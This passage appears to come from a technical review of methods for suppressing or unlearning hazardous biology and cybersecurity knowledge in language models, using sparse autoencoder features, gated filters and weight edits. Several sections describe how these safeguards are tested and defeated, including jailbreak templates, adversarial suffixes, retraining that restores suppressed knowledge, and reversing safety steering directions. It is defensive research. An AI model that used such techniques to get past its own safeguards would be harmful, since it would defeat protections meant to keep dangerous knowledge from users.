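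If the label is right, suppressing this feature should make the model refuse less often, but it made the model fail. A large push on biology text may spoil the answer regardless of what the direction represents. This would fit Farrell and colleagues' finding that random directions worked as well as real feature directions in one of their two models.

The method reduced general ability more than DSG did, probably because it reacts to single tokens. Accuracy on four distant MMLU subjects dropped from 57.1% to 53.5%. With RMU, which Khoriaty and colleagues ran for comparison, accuracy was 31.5% on biology and 58.3% on MMLU. They rank their own method slightly higher than RMU, 0.823 against 0.807, on a score that multiplies the share of MMLU ability kept by the share of WMDP ability lost. A developer who put more weight on general ability would choose RMU.

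Khoriaty and colleagues chose their trigger features by comparing hazardous biology papers with harmless ones, so the features may distinguish between the two. Their RMU models used Wikipedia as the retain set, and they acknowledge that this difference slightly favours their method on subjects close to biology. They also tried to break the suppression with an automated search for text to append to a question, but both their model and the RMU model produced gibberish. Other researchers had already broken established unlearning methods with enough computing power, so the team concluded that its attack had been too weak.

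Another version, ARIA, does not clamp features. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind WMDP, introduced it in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*. They trained their own SAEs on general text, then trained a linear classifier on the SAE features. As the model writes its reply, the classifier uses how often each feature has fired, its highest value so far and its highest value near the start. If the result suggests the forbidden topic, the system replaces the reply with "I don't know."

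With ARIA, WMDP cybersecurity accuracy fell from 32.81% to 0.00% on a small DeepSeek reasoning model and from 32.21% to 0.00% on Gemma 3 1B. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.50 and 1.36 percentage points, respectively. A model that knew nothing about cybersecurity would score about 25% by guessing. A score of zero means that the classifier caught every question the model would otherwise have answered correctly, and it gives no information about what the model knows. Both models were only 7 or 8 points above guessing to begin with.

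ARIA's developers tried to recover the suppressed knowledge by sampling up to 64 replies to each question and counting a leak if any was right, by rewording and reformatting the prompts, and by training the model further. The highest accuracy they recovered was 0.25%. All three attacks left the detector running, and the developers do not describe trying to tune a prompt against it. The tests therefore support ARIA as a safeguard on a provider's own machines, against users who do not adapt to it.

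Several of the features behind some of the false alarms responded to the style of an answer, such as the opening "The correct answer is", and had little to do with computer security. Many of the forget examples had such openings, so the classifier had learned to rely on them. ARIA may therefore be less reliable on hazardous requests that call for a different kind of reply. The team could trace these false alarms to their cause because the features were readable.

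### A gate without a dictionary

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, which uses no SAE. Its detector is a small, separate language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar topics. The developer groups the texts in the forget set by topic and stores the centre of each group's lists. The gate opens if a question's list is close enough to one of these centres.

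For the disruption, GUARD-IT averages the main model's activations on the matching clusters and removes the component that they share with the retain set. What remains is a direction *v*, scaled to the typical size of an activation. The method subtracts part of it and restores the original length:

$$h' = (h - \alpha v)\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha v \rVert}$$

Here *h* is the activation and α sets the strength. This rotates the activation away from the topic without changing its size, which should disturb later layers less than plain subtraction.

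On Zephyr-7B, GUARD-IT lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47% and MMLU accuracy from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU lowered them to 28.20% and 57.50%. No experiment has compared GUARD-IT with DSG on the same model and questions, so it is unknown which suppresses more. But the result shows that a developer can use averaged activations and an off-the-shelf text comparison to bring WMDP accuracy close to chance with little loss of MMLU accuracy. A feature library is one convenient way to build a gate and makes the detector easier to inspect, but the suppression does not require one.

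GUARD-IT sends any question that doesn't open its gate to the unmodified model, and the gate misses some questions on the topic. In a test with harmless invented facts, it opened for 86% of the questions it was supposed to catch and for 74% when the team wrapped them in known jailbreak templates. It opened for only 1% of unrelated questions.

### Unlearning or a filter?

A detector followed by a disruption resembles the content filters that companies already put around their chatbots. The resemblance is explicit in ARIA's theory, which assumes that the intervention leaks nothing once it is active. Under that assumption, leakage on the forbidden topic cannot exceed the detector's miss rate multiplied by the worst possible leak. A similar bound links damage on other topics to the false alarm rate. Both bounds depend on the detector's accuracy and would hold even if the model contained complete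 knowledge of the topic.

Turani and colleagues argue that their method is more than a filter, and they tested this claim on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. Researchers train a model on facts about the authors and then try to remove what it learned about some of them. They can also train a model that never saw those authors and check how closely the unlearned model resembles it. The usual check is a statistical test whose result, called forget quality, should be above 0.05.

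The team kept GUARD-IT's gate and replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the refusing version of Llama 3.2 1B had a forget quality of 0.003, and the rotated one 0.77. The instruction left the model assigning high probabilities to the true answers, while the rotation lowered them, so the rotated model behaved much more like one that had never learned the facts. With 5% of the authors to forget, GUARD-IT scored 0.0014 and also failed the test, although it was still far ahead of the refusing version. ARIA scored 0.0001 on a harder version with 10% of the authors to forget. A low score is expected for a system that replaces replies with "I don't know", because a model that had never heard of an author would usually make something up.

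The rotation also made the forgotten texts detectable. Turani and colleagues ran five standard tests for whether a model has seen a text in training. On four of them, the forgotten texts now looked less familiar than texts the model had never seen. Someone who knows about the defence can reverse the test and identify the forgotten material fairly well, so a disruption that hides an answer can also reveal that someone wanted it hidden.

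All these methods only suppress the knowledge, which may be enough for a provider if the gate catches the dangerous questions. But DSG then works as a filter and should be compared with other filters, and Muhamed and colleagues compared it only with unlearning methods. Turani and colleagues cite earlier work by Thaker and colleagues in which simple prompting matched fine-tuning on WMDP when measured by the model's generated answers. Without such a comparison for DSG, it is hard to say how much it gains from working inside the model.

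Using features as detectors also favours the defender. A provider needs to know when a conversation turns to a dangerous topic, but an attacker already knows what they are asking about, so learning that a biology feature is active does not help them get an answer. This is an inference from how the gates work, as none of these teams tried to use one for elicitation.

### Low scores from a model that stops writing

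A multiple-choice score can also fall because the model has stopped producing text. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) found this in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a reply made of blanks and fills them in over several passes, instead of writing from left to right.

Seo and Kim trained SAEs at three layers and chose the features with the largest difference in squared activation between cybersecurity texts and general texts. They then fine-tuned the model to shrink its activations along those features' directions. They did not gate the change by topic, so it affected every question. For comparison, they did the same with random SAE features and with random directions.

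Strong suppression lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 43.03% to 26.82%. That drop alone doesn't show that unlearning succeeded, because suppressing random SAE features lowered accuracy to about 30.2%, and suppressing random directions lowered it to 32.36%. Suppressing the chosen features had a larger effect, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy more, from 64.61% to 60.34%, compared with 62.19% for random directions.

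When Seo and Kim had the model write its own answers to 100 of the cybersecurity questions with the features suppressed, 91 replies were empty, compared with none from the original model. Suppressing random directions produced 90 empty replies, so the empty replies came from the strength of the suppression and had little to do with which features were chosen.

This did not show in the accuracy figures because of how the test is scored. The evaluator checks which of the letters A to D has the highest probability, without waiting for a reply. In the original model, the four letters together typically had about 98% of the probability at that position. After suppression they had about 0.2%, so the model would almost never write any of them. The evaluator still recorded 27 correct answers on these 100 questions, including 24 on questions where the model wrote nothing. The training may be part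 of the cause, because it preserved the relative probabilities of the four letters on MMLU questions but did not limit how small all four could become.

Weaker suppression avoided some of the collapse but removed most of the advantage of the chosen features. At the gentlest setting, suppressing the chosen features lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 38.00%, while suppressing random directions lowered it to 38.10% and left MMLU accuracy slightly higher. The two were again almost equal in a separate comparison over three training runs. Seo and Kim also tried choosing different features for the early, middle and late passes. The active features changed from pass to pass, but adapting the choice to them brought no clear benefit.

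Selectivity is poor partly because an activation can have a large component along a feature's direction without making the feature fire. In the toy dictionary, the croissant feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). It fires on the activation (3.1, 3.9) but not on (−3, −4), which points the opposite way. Both activations have components of about 5 in magnitude along the feature's direction, so fine-tuning that shrinks activations along it affects both. Seo and Kim measured this problem in LLaDA. In the early and middle passes, the chosen features fired more strongly on the cybersecurity texts, but the general texts had larger components along the same directions.

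These results do not apply directly to DSG, which works on a different kind of model, leaves the weights unchanged and has a gate to protect unrelated questions. GUARD-IT also shows that disrupting a model need not stop it from answering coherently. On TOFU, a classifier trained to spot gibberish rated its answers about the forgotten authors as nearly as clean as the original model's. But DSG's main evidence on hazardous subjects is the same kind of multiple-choice accuracy that was misleading in LLaDA, and its MT-Bench score comes from general conversation, where the gate should rarely trigger suppression. Counting the empty and incoherent replies to flagged questions would show whether the biology score of 29.64% comes from a model that answers wrongly or one that has stopped answering.

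## Writing the suppression into the model's weights

DSG, GUARD-IT and ARIA all rely on code that runs alongside the model, so a downloaded weight file doesn't include them. A developer who wants to release a model openly needs a change to the weights themselves. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) uses public feature libraries to make one, fine-tuning the model until chosen SAE features stop firing on hazardous text. Training requires the SAEs, but running the finished model does not.

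The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, whose original weights are still public. To get real protection, a developer would have to obtain SAEs for a new model and apply CRISP before publishing the model's weights.

### Choosing features by count and by strength

CRISP selects features with two measures. Let $a_i^{(t)}$ be the activation of feature *i* at token *t*. The first measure counts the tokens on which the feature fires in the forget set and subtracts the count for the retain set:

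$$\Delta\phi_i = \#\{t \in forget : a_i^{(t)} > 0\} - \#\{t \in retain : a_i^{(t)} > 0\}$$

The second adds up the feature's activation over each set and divides one total by the other:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\sum_{t \in forget} a_i^{(t)}}{\sum_{t \in retain} a_i^{(t)} + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. CRISP takes the *k* features with the largest difference in counts, then drops any whose ratio is below 3.

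As in DSG, the ratio removes features that are common in any text, and the other measure removes distinctive features that hardly ever fire.

The choice of retain set is at least as important as the formulas. Farrell and colleagues compared biology with general text, whereas CRISP compares abstracts on expert-level virology with abstracts on general biology. A feature for biology as a whole fires on both sets of abstracts, so CRISP does not select it for suppression. For cybersecurity, both sets come from GitHub, one gathered with search terms linked to attacks and the other with terms such as "databases".

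Ashuach and colleagues looked up the selected features on Neuronpedia. Most of the biology features had labels about infection and disease, but in Gemma one was labelled as being about flowers and another about financial crises. The flower feature also fired on text about viruses, and the financial crisis feature fired on reports of poisoning and terrorism. Either the features mix several concepts or the labels are incomplete. Comparing two sets of text found both features, which a keyword search of the labels would have missed.

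### The three losses

CRISP then trains the model with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{unlearn} + \beta L_{retain} + \gamma L_{coherence}$$

The unlearning loss is the average, over tokens in the forget set and over the selected features *S*, of

$$a_i^{(t)} + \lambda c_t$$

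where $c_t$ is the mean activation of all features at that token and λ is a constant. The $a_i^{(t)}$ term falls as the selected features go quiet. The other term does not depend on which features CRISP selected, so as written it also rewards a lower level of feature activity in general on hazardous text.

The retention loss, which RMU also uses, keeps activations on the retain set close to the original model's. The coherence loss applies the same penalty at the last layer to 20 short passages per subject. A language model wrote these passages about harmless topics related to the hazardous ones, such as how vaccines work. They are meant to keep the model's writing coherent when a conversation comes near the hazardous subject.

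CRISP's unlearning loss is narrower than RMU's, which pushes the whole activation towards a random direction. It is also easier to minimize without removing any knowledge, because it only requires the features to be inactive. The facts could remain in the weights and reach the output through directions that the SAE does not capture.

### Results on biology and cybersecurity

Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and ELM, which trains a model to treat the target subject as it would a harmless alternative. They tried 200 settings for each method, used half of the WMDP questions to choose the best, and reported scores on the other half. "Related" in the table is accuracy on high-school and college questions in biology or computer science. For fluency, another language model gave scores from 0 to 2 to continuations of 100 sentence openings per subject. The remaining figures are percentages,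 except the overall score, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Test | Method | WMDP | Related | MMLU | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biology | Original | 68.29 | 76.81 | 61.15 | 1.24 | 56.60 |
| | ELM | 41.44 | 62.17 | 55.31 | 0.25 | 33.93 |
| | RMU | 34.54 | 67.75 | 59.50 | 0.56 | 52.51 |
| | CRISP | 30.93 | 74.13 | 60.28 | 0.77 | 60.10 |
| Gemma, biology | Original | 55.26 | 55.27 | 46.30 | 1.07 | 54.37 |
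| | ELM | 27.80 | 40.54 | 35.80 | 0.14 | 22.13 |
| | RMU | 27.79 | 48.77 | 42.77 | 0.76 | 51.91 |
| | CRISP | 29.67 | 54.45 | 46.33 | 0.92 | 56.70 |
| Llama, cybersecurity | Original | 40.95 | 54.00 | 61.15 | 1.27 | 61.32 |
| | ELM | 30.78 | 53.00 | 58.56 | 0.99 | 58.91 |
| | RMU | 33.70 | 55.00 | 61.15 | 0.68 | 52.47 |
| | CRISP | 29.38 | 53.00 | 58.86 | 1.14 | 61.74 |
| Gemma, cybersecurity | Original | 33.90 | 39.00 | 46.30 | 1.05 | 52.57 |
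| | ELM | 28.87 | 29.00 | 38.71 | 0.76 | 43.33 |
| | RMU | 28.67 | 36.00 | 44.79 | 0.64 | 44.79 |
| | CRISP | 27.26 | 38.00 | 46.26 | 0.81 | 49.02 |

CRISP's clearest advantage over RMU is that it preserves more harmless biology knowledge. On both models, CRISP brought accuracy on hazardous biology close to chance while lowering accuracy on related harmless biology by less than three points. RMU lowered harmless-biology accuracy by nine points on Llama and six and a half on Gemma.

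The evidence that CRISP unlearns more than RMU is weaker. On Llama, biology accuracy is 3.6 points lower after CRISP than after RMU, but the test has about 640 questions, so the gap could be chance. On Gemma, RMU and ELM both lowered accuracy slightly more than CRISP did, though they did more damage elsewhere.

The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret because the models had little cybersecurity knowledge to begin with. The original Gemma scored only nine points above chance. The related scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that the test had about 100 questions. RMU's two-point lead over CRISP on Llama may therefore be a difference of only two answers.

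### What the overall score rewards

The overall score is a harmonic mean of five numbers. If *U* is accuracy on the hazardous questions, *R* accuracy on related questions, *M* the MMLU score and *F* fluency, then

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{5}{\frac{1}{100-U} + \frac{1}{R} + \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{50F} + \frac{1}{50C}}$$

*C* is a second rating from 0 to 2, for how well the continuation sticks to the subject of the prompt. CRISP and RMU both scored 1.58 on it for Llama biology. A harmonic mean punishes low values heavily, and fluency is the lowest of the five for both methods. For Llama biology, the terms in the denominator, multiplied by 1,000, are as follows:

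| Term | CRISP | RMU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, 100 − *U* | 14.48 | 15.28 | 0.80 |
| Related knowledge | 13.49 | 14.76 | 1.27 |
| MMLU | 16.59 | 16.81 | 0.22 |
| Fluency | 25.97 | 35.71 | 9.74 |
| Subject | 12.66 | 12.66 | 0.00 |
| Total | 83.19 | 95.22 | 12.03 |

Dividing 5,000 by the totals gives the published scores, 60.10 for CRISP and 52.51 for RMU. Fluency accounts for 81% of the difference between the totals and unlearning for less than 7%. Giving RMU CRISP's fluency and changing nothing else would raise its score to 58.50, while giving it CRISP's accuracy on the hazardous questions instead would raise it only to 52.96.

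CRISP's lead in the overall score therefore comes mostly from more fluent writing. Fluency has some value, because a model that breaks down whenever someone mentions infection is a poor product. Given an opening about carcinogens, the RMU version of Gemma repeated the same sentences and the ELM version produced strings of formatting code, while the CRISP version continued with a readable passage about mutations. The fluency test also partly guards against the problem in LLaDA, where a low WMDP score came from a model that had stopped writing. But the test reveals little about how much hazardous knowledge is left.

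On cybersecurity, the unmodified Gemma scored 52.57, higher than with any of the three methods. On Harry Potter, RMU scored higher than CRISP on Llama, 58.02 against 53.81, although CRISP lowered accuracy on the books further, to 29.52% against 34.19%. The RMU version wrote more fluently, scoring 0.82 against 0.64.

### Training the knowledge back in

Ashuach and colleagues designed CRISP for people who hold the model's weights and can therefore train it further, but they did not test whether further training brings the knowledge back. They acknowledge that some of the knowledge may remain and that resistance to deliberate extraction is an open question. Their results show that the suppression is persistent, in that nobody can switch it off by leaving out a line of code, but not that the knowledge has been deleted.

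Another group has since run the missing test on less dangerous material. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, applied CRISP and RMU to 18 concepts, including baseball, the Second World War and cannabis. They then trained each unlearned model on a small set of paragraphs about the concept and repeated their four-choice questions. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

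| Model | Method | Original | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CRISP | 73.3 | 32.9 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 73.3 | 43.4 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CRISP | 84.4 | 36.9 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 84.4 | 22.8 | 70 |

Llama regained about four-fifths of the accuracy it had lost to CRISP and about three-quarters of what it had lost to RMU. Choosing the target with interpretable features did not make the unlearning last. Nobody has run the same test on CRISP with the WMDP questions, but there is no obvious reason to expect unlearning to last longer for virology than for baseball.

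CRISP also did more damage to neighbouring topics here than in its developers' tests. Llama's accuracy on subjects similar to the target fell from 79.3% to 43.4% when it had to write its own answers. A likely cause is the retain set, for which Suslik and colleagues used general Wikipedia sentences. CRISP's developers had used harmless text from the same field as the target, which trains the model to limit the suppression to the target.

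### Editing the weights directly

PISCES, from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, changes the weights without any fine-tuning. It works on the MLPs, the blocks in each layer that earlier research has linked to the recall of facts. An MLP's output is a weighted sum

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,v_i$$

in which the vectors *vᵢ* are fixed rows of weights and the input determines how much of each to add. Since the output is built from these vectors, an SAE trained on MLP outputs can also read the vectors themselves. PISCES passes every *vᵢ* through the encoder and looks for those that strongly activate a feature of the target concept. It sets that feature to a negative value, decodes the result and writes it back into the model. This is the negative clamp again, applied once to the weights instead of to every activation.

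The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. To choose features, the team checked which words each feature makes more or less likely in the output, then filtered the candidates by hand. They tested 11 concepts with open questions and scored each model as a percentage of the original model's accuracy:

| | Gemma, RMU | Gemma, PISCES | Llama, RMU | Llama, PISCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target concept | 21.8 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
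| Similar topics | 77.2 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| Target after further training | 79.4 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 65.4 |

The two methods suppressed the concept about equally well on Llama, but PISCES's suppression survived much better when Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained the models on text about the concept. Even with PISCES, half to two-thirds of the original accuracy came back. They had removed every passage that contained an answer to a test question, so the recovery is good evidence that the models still had the knowledge.

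Suslik and colleagues, who include two of PISCES's developers, left it out of their main comparison because it does poorly on multiple-choice questions. A model edited with PISCES often cannot produce an answer but can still recognise it. Gemma showed the same pattern after CRISP in their tests, scoring 2.1% on open questions and 32.9% on multiple-choice ones, though guessing accounts for much of the difference. WMDP's multiple-choice format, despite its faults, can therefore reveal knowledge that open questions would miss.

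Suslik and colleagues suspected that unlearned knowledge comes back partly because these methods leave the embeddings alone. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model assigns to each token before the first layer, and it already carries some meaning. Their method, EMBER, breaks embeddings down into shared directions and subtracts those that belong to the target:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

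Here *e_t* is the embedding of token *t*, *F* is the set of directions for the concept, *Y* gives the amount of each direction *z* in the embedding, and δ sets the strength. After the team combined this with edits to the MLPs to remove Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry but could no longer identify Harry Potter.

Adding EMBER to CRISP lowered the accuracy that models reached after further training, from 55% to 42% on Gemma and from 76% to 52% on Llama. The choice of directions mattered, since on Llama EMBER alone cut accuracy on the target concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%, while random noise in the same embeddings left it at 76.9%.

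The most durable version did not use an SAE. For each concept, the team decomposed the MLP activations on 300 sentences about it and 300 neutral ones, removed the concept's directions from the MLP weights, and edited the embeddings. Llama's accuracy fell to 29.1% and rose only to 35% after further training. The edits also lowered MMLU accuracy from 65.0% to 60.4%.

Suslik and colleagues infer that locating directions and editing them out of the weights resists relearning better than fine-tuning does. PISCES used public SAEs, and its results fit this inference, so how the weights are changed may matter more than where the directions come from. But the two direct methods use different dictionaries and different edits, so comparing them cannot show which matters more.

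### Broad topics and narrow targets

A public library was enough for CRISP to lower test scores on a subject as broad as virology. It was also enough for SSPU, a variant of RMU that Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025). They used a Gemma Scope SAE to find the features most and least active on cybersecurity text, and treated each group's directions as a subspace, which is the set of all activations that can be built from those directions.

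SSPU keeps RMU's two losses but draws the random target from the subspace of the least active features. It adds a penalty on weight changes that fall outside the subspace of the most active ones:

$$L_{reg} = \sum_p \lVert (I - UU^\top)(p - p_0) \rVert^2$$

Here *p* is a set of weights, *p₀* is its original value and *U* is a basis for the subspace of the most active features. The matrix in brackets removes the part of the change in the weights that lies within this subspace, so the penalty applies only to the rest.

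On the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues report that their method left WMDP cybersecurity accuracy 3.22% lower than RMU did. Under four kinds of jailbreak prompt, accuracy was 2.83% lower than with RMU and 13.59% lower than with SAE steering. These gains are modest, and the steering baseline was weak because it used a single feature. The restriction on weight changes is also loose, since the 1,024 feature directions used can span up to 44% of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma's activations. Much of the benefit could therefore come from mildly limiting the weight changes, and little from the meaning of the features.

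A library is less useful when it has no precise feature for the target. PISCES did well on golf and baseball, for which the SAEs had precise features, and worse on uranium, for which they did not. Across the 11 concepts in Gemma, the better the features matched the concept, the lower the model's accuracy on it after removal (correlation −0.72). When precise features exist, the library saves a lot of computation. By the team's estimate, PISCES needs less than a fifth as much as RMU to remove one concept from Gemma, not counting the training of the SAEs, which the library's publisher has already done.

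Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, give a reason why narrow targets are often missing. An SAE learns by reconstructing activations, and it gains most from features that explain a lot of variation. In a simplified model, if concept *j* contributes energy *Eⱼ* (its average squared size) and the SAE captures a share *Cⱼ* of it, the reconstruction loss is

$$L_{rec} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

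An SAE lowers its training loss more by capturing another tenth of a large concept than another tenth of a small one. The researchers measured this imbalance in a small Qwen model trained on TOFU's fictional authors. After they removed the background directions from text about the authors to be forgotten, the three main directions of background text had about 329 times the energy of the three main directions that remained. Facts about one author can therefore strongly affect an answer while having almost no effect on the SAE's training.

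Their alternative, SCALPEL, trains an SAE for the particular target. It rewrites the facts about each author in many forms, including quiz questions, biographies and translations into other languages and back. An extra loss then makes the feature activations similar across texts about the same author and different from those on background text. For each token, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{A^+}{A^+ + A^-}$$

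where *A⁺* adds up the token's similarity to others about the same author and *A⁻* its similarity to background tokens.

SCALPEL's best features for an author were on average 24.5 times as active on that author as on the background, compared with 1.9 times for an ordinary SAE. On three models with one to two billion parameters, subtracting SCALPEL's features balanced forgetting and general ability much better than subtracting ordinary ones, and the results were competitive with RMU.

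SCALPEL subtracts the features while the model runs, so it has the weakness that CRISP was designed to fix. Zehavi and colleagues say that it does not erase the stored knowledge, and they suggest using its features to guide permanent edits as a next step. They also trained the ordinary SAE in their comparison themselves. The experiment used invented authors, for whom no public library could have contained features, so it does not show how well a large library covers narrow subjects in a model's original training data.

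If the energy argument holds for real subjects, a public library would tend to have features for virology as a whole but few for a particular dangerous procedure. A defender using the library would have to suppress a broad area to be sure of covering the procedure, and an attacker would find a feature for the field but not for the step they lacked.

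## Finding features by keyword and turning them up or down

DSG, CRISP and the clamping method from 2024 all select features by comparing hazardous text with ordinary text, so a developer needs a collection of each. With a public library, a developer can instead type the subject into a search box and use whatever features come up. Muhamed and colleagues tried this with Neuronpedia, in the most direct test so far of whether someone can use a library's labels to find features that affect answers on hazardous subjects.

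### Searching for two words

The team searched for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the top 20 features for each. The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and the features came from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 3 of 26, as in their main tests. They then used DSG, which clamps the chosen features when they fire on a large enough share of a question. They selected the features without using any hazardous papers or code.

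Muhamed and colleagues report that this version suppressed WMDP answers better than RMU or fixed clamping on both subjects. They present the result as a graph without exact accuracies, so how much better it did is unclear. The biology result is stronger evidence for the keyword search, because RMU had done unusually badly on cybersecurity in the team's main tests.

The team calls this setting zero-shot, meaning that the method uses no examples of what it should suppress. But they used the test questions to choose a threshold. They tried nine, from 10% to 90% of a question's tokens, and found that 60% worked best for biology and 20% for cybersecurity. A developer without the test questions would not know which threshold to pick. The team also took the clamp strength from earlier runs that they had tuned with the full data.

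This problem is smaller in practice because a developer who has no hazardous text still has plenty of ordinary text, and DSG normally sets its threshold from ordinary text alone. Combining keyword search with that procedure would be a fairer test, but the team did not try it.

### What the labels named

The 20 biology labels cover subjects such as cellular functions, genetics, laboratory procedures and biotechnology. The one closest to a hazard concerns medical conditions and associated microorganisms. No label names a particular pathogen, toxin or weapon.

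The cybersecurity labels fit their topic even more loosely. About seven concern computer security, including encryption and cyber threats. Another five are about security or safety in general, and one of these is about national security. The remaining eight are about computing and technology, including one for digital citizenship.

Muhamed and colleagues describe the features as topically precise and show them activating on words such as "bacteria" and "infection" in one sample text and "encryption" and "data" in another. The features are precise enough to identify the field, but the same words also appear in harmless texts such as nursing textbooks and banks' privacy policies.

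Such broad features can still suppress answers to WMDP's biology questions, because DSG only has to detect that a question is about biology. The test for side effects could not reveal harm to related but harmless topics, because its MMLU questions again covered only distant subjects. A guardrail built partly on features for general computing might therefore block harmless programming questions without lowering its score on this test. The experiment supports keyword search as a way to switch off a whole field, but it doesn't show that the search can separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

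This coarseness hinders an attacker more than a defender. A defender who blocks too much has a worse product but still blocks the dangerous question. An attacker who turns up a genetics feature only pushes the model towards genetics, which asking a question about genetics already does. If the attacker lacks a particular fact or procedure, no label in the list points to it.

Larger dictionaries may have more specific labels. The keyword test used one of the smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries, and some in Gemma Scope 2 have a million features. More specific features would let a defender block hazardous material without blocking as much harmless material. They would help an attacker only if turning up a feature could improve the content of an answer.

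### The same direction with the opposite sign

In principle, any direction that suppresses something can also promote it, so publishing a direction for defenders also gives it to attackers. Researchers acknowledge this in their ethics statements. Morise (2026) warns in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* that reversing a direction that makes a model safer may make it less safe. Muhamed and colleagues write that malicious actors could adapt their techniques for more sophisticated attacks. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) accept in *Steering LLMs?* that steering could bring out dangerous capabilities that an open model already has, but consider the added risk insignificant compared with that of ordinary fine-tuning.

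The argument works best for a behaviour such as refusal. If a model refuses a question it could answer, weakening the refusal may be enough to get the answer. Morise tested this kind of behaviour by building a steering direction from harmful and harmless replies to harmful requests, then pushing Llama 3.1 8B towards the harmless ones. Another language model rated the steered replies to jailbreak prompts as safer. Morise did not try pushing the other way, which could plausibly make the replies more harmful.

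Labels would have helped only to a limited extent in finding this direction. Four of its ten most influential features fired on safety-related content or on phrases that accept or refuse a request. The other six fired on conversational phrases such as "Thank you for sharing", so a keyword search for "safety" would probably have missed them.

The argument is weaker for knowledge. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that croissant dough needs to rest for only two minutes. Turning up the croissant feature may make the model mention croissants more often, but it will not correct the resting time. If the model had learned the right time, turning the feature down far enough could make its answer wrong in many ways. Any wrong answer is enough for a defender, but an attacker needs the right one. Turning a feature up could help an attacker only if the model has the right answer and something keeps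 it out of the output. Researchers have tested this case with harmless facts.

### Detecting a subject and writing about it

A feature that activates on text about a subject may do little to make the model write about that subject. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words in the text the model reads, from output features, which change the words it writes.

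To measure the difference, they apply to each feature's direction the calculation that normally turns the model's final activation into a score for every token, and list the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then take the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly. The input score is the share of these tokens that also appear in the list.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and push hard on the feature. They take the token from the list that the model then ranks highest, and compute

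$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{after} - P_{before}$$

Here *r* is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, *p* is its probability and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. For example, if the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens and turning up the croissant feature moves "croissant" from rank 5,000 (probability 0.00001) to rank 1 (probability 0.3), the output score is about 0.3. A feature that fires on the word "croissant" but never makes the model write it would score close to 0.

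Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed. Few features in any layer scored high on both. When the researchers strongly turned up an early feature that activates on the word "primary", the model wrote "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. When they turned up a late feature for hair by the right amount, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

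The keyword experiment used layer 3, where most features are detectors. That suits DSG, since its gate needs to detect the subject and a strong clamp in an early layer can disrupt everything after it. But layer 3 is a poor place to look for features that make a model write about biology, so the search's success as a defence is little evidence of whether the same 20 features would help an attacker. Library labels have a similar bias towards detection, because labellers usually write them from the passages on which a feature fires. Arad and colleagues conclude that such activations poorly predict which features will steer well.

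Their output score is a better guide. They steered with each feature, let the model write up to 20 tokens, and counted how many of those tokens were in the feature's list. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Computing the output score takes only one run of the model per feature and no text about the subject, so an attacker can use it as easily as a defender. But the token count doesn't measure accuracy, and a model could get a high count by writing only false statements about the feature's subject.

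### Which features respond to a push

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the SAE alone how strongly a user would have to steer a feature. They picked features that fire more often on safety-related requests than on neutral text and that affect the output. Then they turned each one up in steps and recorded the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

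Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary needed less strength, probably because steering a feature also moves the activation towards its neighbours. In the toy dictionary, the croissant direction, (0.6, 0.8), overlaps with bread, (1, 0), and France, (0, 1), so a push of 10 units towards croissants also moves the activation 6 units towards bread and 8 towards France. If those neighbours promote the same behaviour, a small push is enough. But the features that are easiest to steer may also be the least precise, because steering them affects the most neighbours.

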